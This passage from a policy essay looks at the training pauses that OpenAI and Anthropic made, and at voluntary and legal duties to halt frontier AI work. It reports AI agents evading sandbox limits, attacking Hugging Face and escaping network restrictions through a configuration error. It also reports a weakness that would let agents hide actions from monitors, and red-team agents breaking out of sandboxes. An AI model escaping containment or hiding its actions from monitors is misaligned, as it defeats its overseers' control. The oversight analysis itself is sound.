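In two of these ten decisions, the company went ahead with a release but added restrictions. The other eight stopped or delayed work. Capability alone prompted only one of these, the partial halt to work with Astra on 7 August. Incidents alone prompted two, an incident and a capability finding together prompted another two, and alignment tests or precaution prompted the remaining three.

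OpenAI has also restricted its staff's use of a model built to work for long periods, again in response to a visible problem. According to OpenAI, earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit the limits of a sandbox, but this one often kept looking for ways around them.

In May 2025, an if-then commitment worked roughly as its supporters intended. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for helping people make weapons, so it acted as though the model had. The safeguards were ready, and Anthropic did not pause. We can conclude from this that a threshold can make a company prepare, which is valuable, but we can't tell whether Anthropic would have stopped if the safeguards had been late.

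The halt on 7 August is a better test. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused any work with Astra that didn't meet its strictest security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that some training and evaluation of Astra met the requirements, while a significant amount of other work remained paused. It was moving safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first. So a capability finding did stop some work at a leading developer.

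Even this example doesn't show the effect of a threshold alone. OpenAI had begun to tighten its security after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so more of the work with Astra fell short of its security requirements than would have a month earlier. Without the attack, the same finding might have stopped much less work.

OpenAI gave both the attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the hold on its largest run. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the evidence about Astra would have been enough without the attack.

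OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It formally rated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

OpenAI had treated Astra as possibly Critical, the most serious rating in its framework, since 7 August. That gave it 27 days to prepare, so it would be unfair to say that the rating held up the release for only two days. The framework also permits a release once the safeguards are sufficient. But OpenAI decided for itself that they were sufficient, and less than three weeks later a training run at the company exploited a configuration error to escape its network restrictions. The escape doesn't show that releasing Astra was a mistake, but it does suggest that OpenAI was too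 confident in its controls.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the pause that followed the escape ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed training without internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that this was 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which is probably a mistake, because the pause began straight after the incident.

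During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Some found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and used them to leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. The Tribune quotes OpenAI's conclusion that agents had no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The company fixed the flaws before it restarted.

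The 11 days were productive, and a company with all its agents running might not have found time for the same work. But outsiders had little chance to check the result. OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed until 23 October, 22 days after doing so. A day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reported new weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

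Anthropic's postponement of pretraining is different because Mathur reports that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted it. Amodei said that the company had raised the safety and security standards it required before training its next generation of models. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. The postponement is the longest training delay in the table, and the company announced it nine months after dropping its promise to pause.

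So Anthropic made its most substantial halt when it had no obligation to stop. The promise could still have been important, even if a careful company will stop anyway, because a voluntary halt lasts only as long as the company wants it to, and nobody can plan around a halt the company may not choose to make. Outsiders also can't confirm that Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

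All the training pauses with a known length were short. At the 9-fold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, effective compute grows by about 7 percent in 11 days, 9 percent in two weeks and 29 percent in six weeks. Amodei considers six weeks substantial when rivals are only months apart. OpenAI says its security work brought great cost and delay, and estimates that monitoring alone adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored activity. These are real sacrifices for a company in a race, but they don't show what either company would do if the evidence justified a year-long pause.

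### What the law requires

A law can require developers to stop, but current rules mostly require them to disclose what they are doing.

| Rule | Status | Duties to halt | Duties to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Voluntary | Not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company can't keep its risks below the thresholds the company has set | Publish a safety framework and explain how the company follows it |
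| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act is binding, but companies choose whether to sign the code | Under the code, to go ahead only if the company judges the risks acceptable. Under the Act, regulators can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the market | Report serious incidents, and give regulators documents about the model and its risks |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | No set threshold for stopping, but large developers must follow their own published frameworks | Publish a framework, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents |
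| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | No set threshold for stopping | Publish a framework and notify the state of serious incidents |

The Seoul commitments come closest to a general promise to pause. Companies that signed them agreed not to develop a model at all in the extreme case. But each company sets its own thresholds and faces no penalty for ignoring them.

The European code is stricter because it is tied to a binding law, the AI Act. A company that signs the code agrees to continue developing a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, so the burden of proof falls on the company. It might therefore have to stop developing a model with no known fault if it couldn't show that its safeguards were good enough. However, the company makes the first judgement, and companies that don't sign can meet their duties under the Act in other ways. Regulators have the clearest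 power over models on the European market. It would be much harder for them to regulate a model that an American company uses only in its own research.

SB 53 may make some promises to pause enforceable, but it doesn't specify when a developer must stop. A large developer has to comply with the safety framework it publishes, so if the framework includes a promise to pause at a threshold, continuing without a pause could break the law. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though a court case would also embarrass it. The developer could also remove the promise without penalty, as long as it publishes the revised framework with its reasons.

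It isn't clear that Anthropic's promises in its scaling policy fall under this duty. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations, and Anthropic says in the policy that it uses other documents to address legal requirements that differ from the policy. This is a sensible way to keep legal duties separate from voluntary goals. But a law that requires companies to keep whatever they promise also gives them a reason to promise less.

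The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law instead requires disclosure, as California's does. As Business Standard points out, neither state limits how quickly models can improve.

Disclosure can still help bring about a pause, because people can more easily ask why a company hasn't stopped if it has had to publish its thresholds. But a developer can disclose only what it knows, so it could comply fully while its models had a fault that nobody had found.

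### Amodei's proposed regulator

For years Anthropic supported laws that required little more than disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explains that the dangers were still unclear in 2023 and 2024, and he feared that a law written too early would impose pointless duties and miss the real risks. He thought it better to make companies report what they found and use that information to write a more precise law later. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for such a law.

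He proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. Any model above a certain amount of compute would have to be tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A government agency could run the tests or license private organisations to do so. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it.

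The regulator would use compute to decide which models to test, but not to stop any of them. If it had to find an unacceptable risk before stopping a model, it could easily let through one with a well-hidden fault. Much would depend on who had the burden of proof. If the regulator had to prove that a model was dangerous, the developer would benefit from whatever the tests missed. The regulator could stop a highly capable model with a weak safety argument if the developer had to prove that the model was safe.

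The June proposal also covered only deployment, not training. Amodei wrote that the most powerful models might one day seem less like aircraft and more like nuclear material, and would then need tougher rules, but he didn't want to propose those rules before the evidence supported them. Five months later he went further. Under the plan Mathur describes, companies would have to assess risks from alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could then block training and internal use as well as release, and independent evaluators inside each company would have the same kind of access as employees.

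Power over training matters a great deal when a model may have undetected faults, because a regulator that controls only releases couldn't stop a misaligned model from helping to build its successor. But the regulator would have to decide whether to block a training run before there is a model to test, based on the size of the planned run, the abilities of earlier models and the developer's safeguards. It would also need to know about the run in advance, which is one reason to have evaluators inside the company.

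This change partly answers Williams and Freund, who argued in early 2026 that a company blaming its retreat on a lack of collective action should be campaigning harder for regulation. Anthropic would also benefit from a law that bound its competitors, but any solution has to bind them, because careful companies can stop without losing their place only if the others stop too.

The main objection is that officials could abuse the power to block a training run, by favouring a company's rivals or punishing it for its politics. In June, Amodei wanted to confine the power to the four dangers and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Clear thresholds would help, because a company could compare its treatment with everyone else's, but the proposals so far don't include them. Business Standard notes that there is no agreed measure of when an AI system becomes too capable to use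 without restrictions, and no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help to train its successor. Until there is agreement on these, a regulator would probably find it easier in court to defend a limit on compute than a refusal based on a disputed test.
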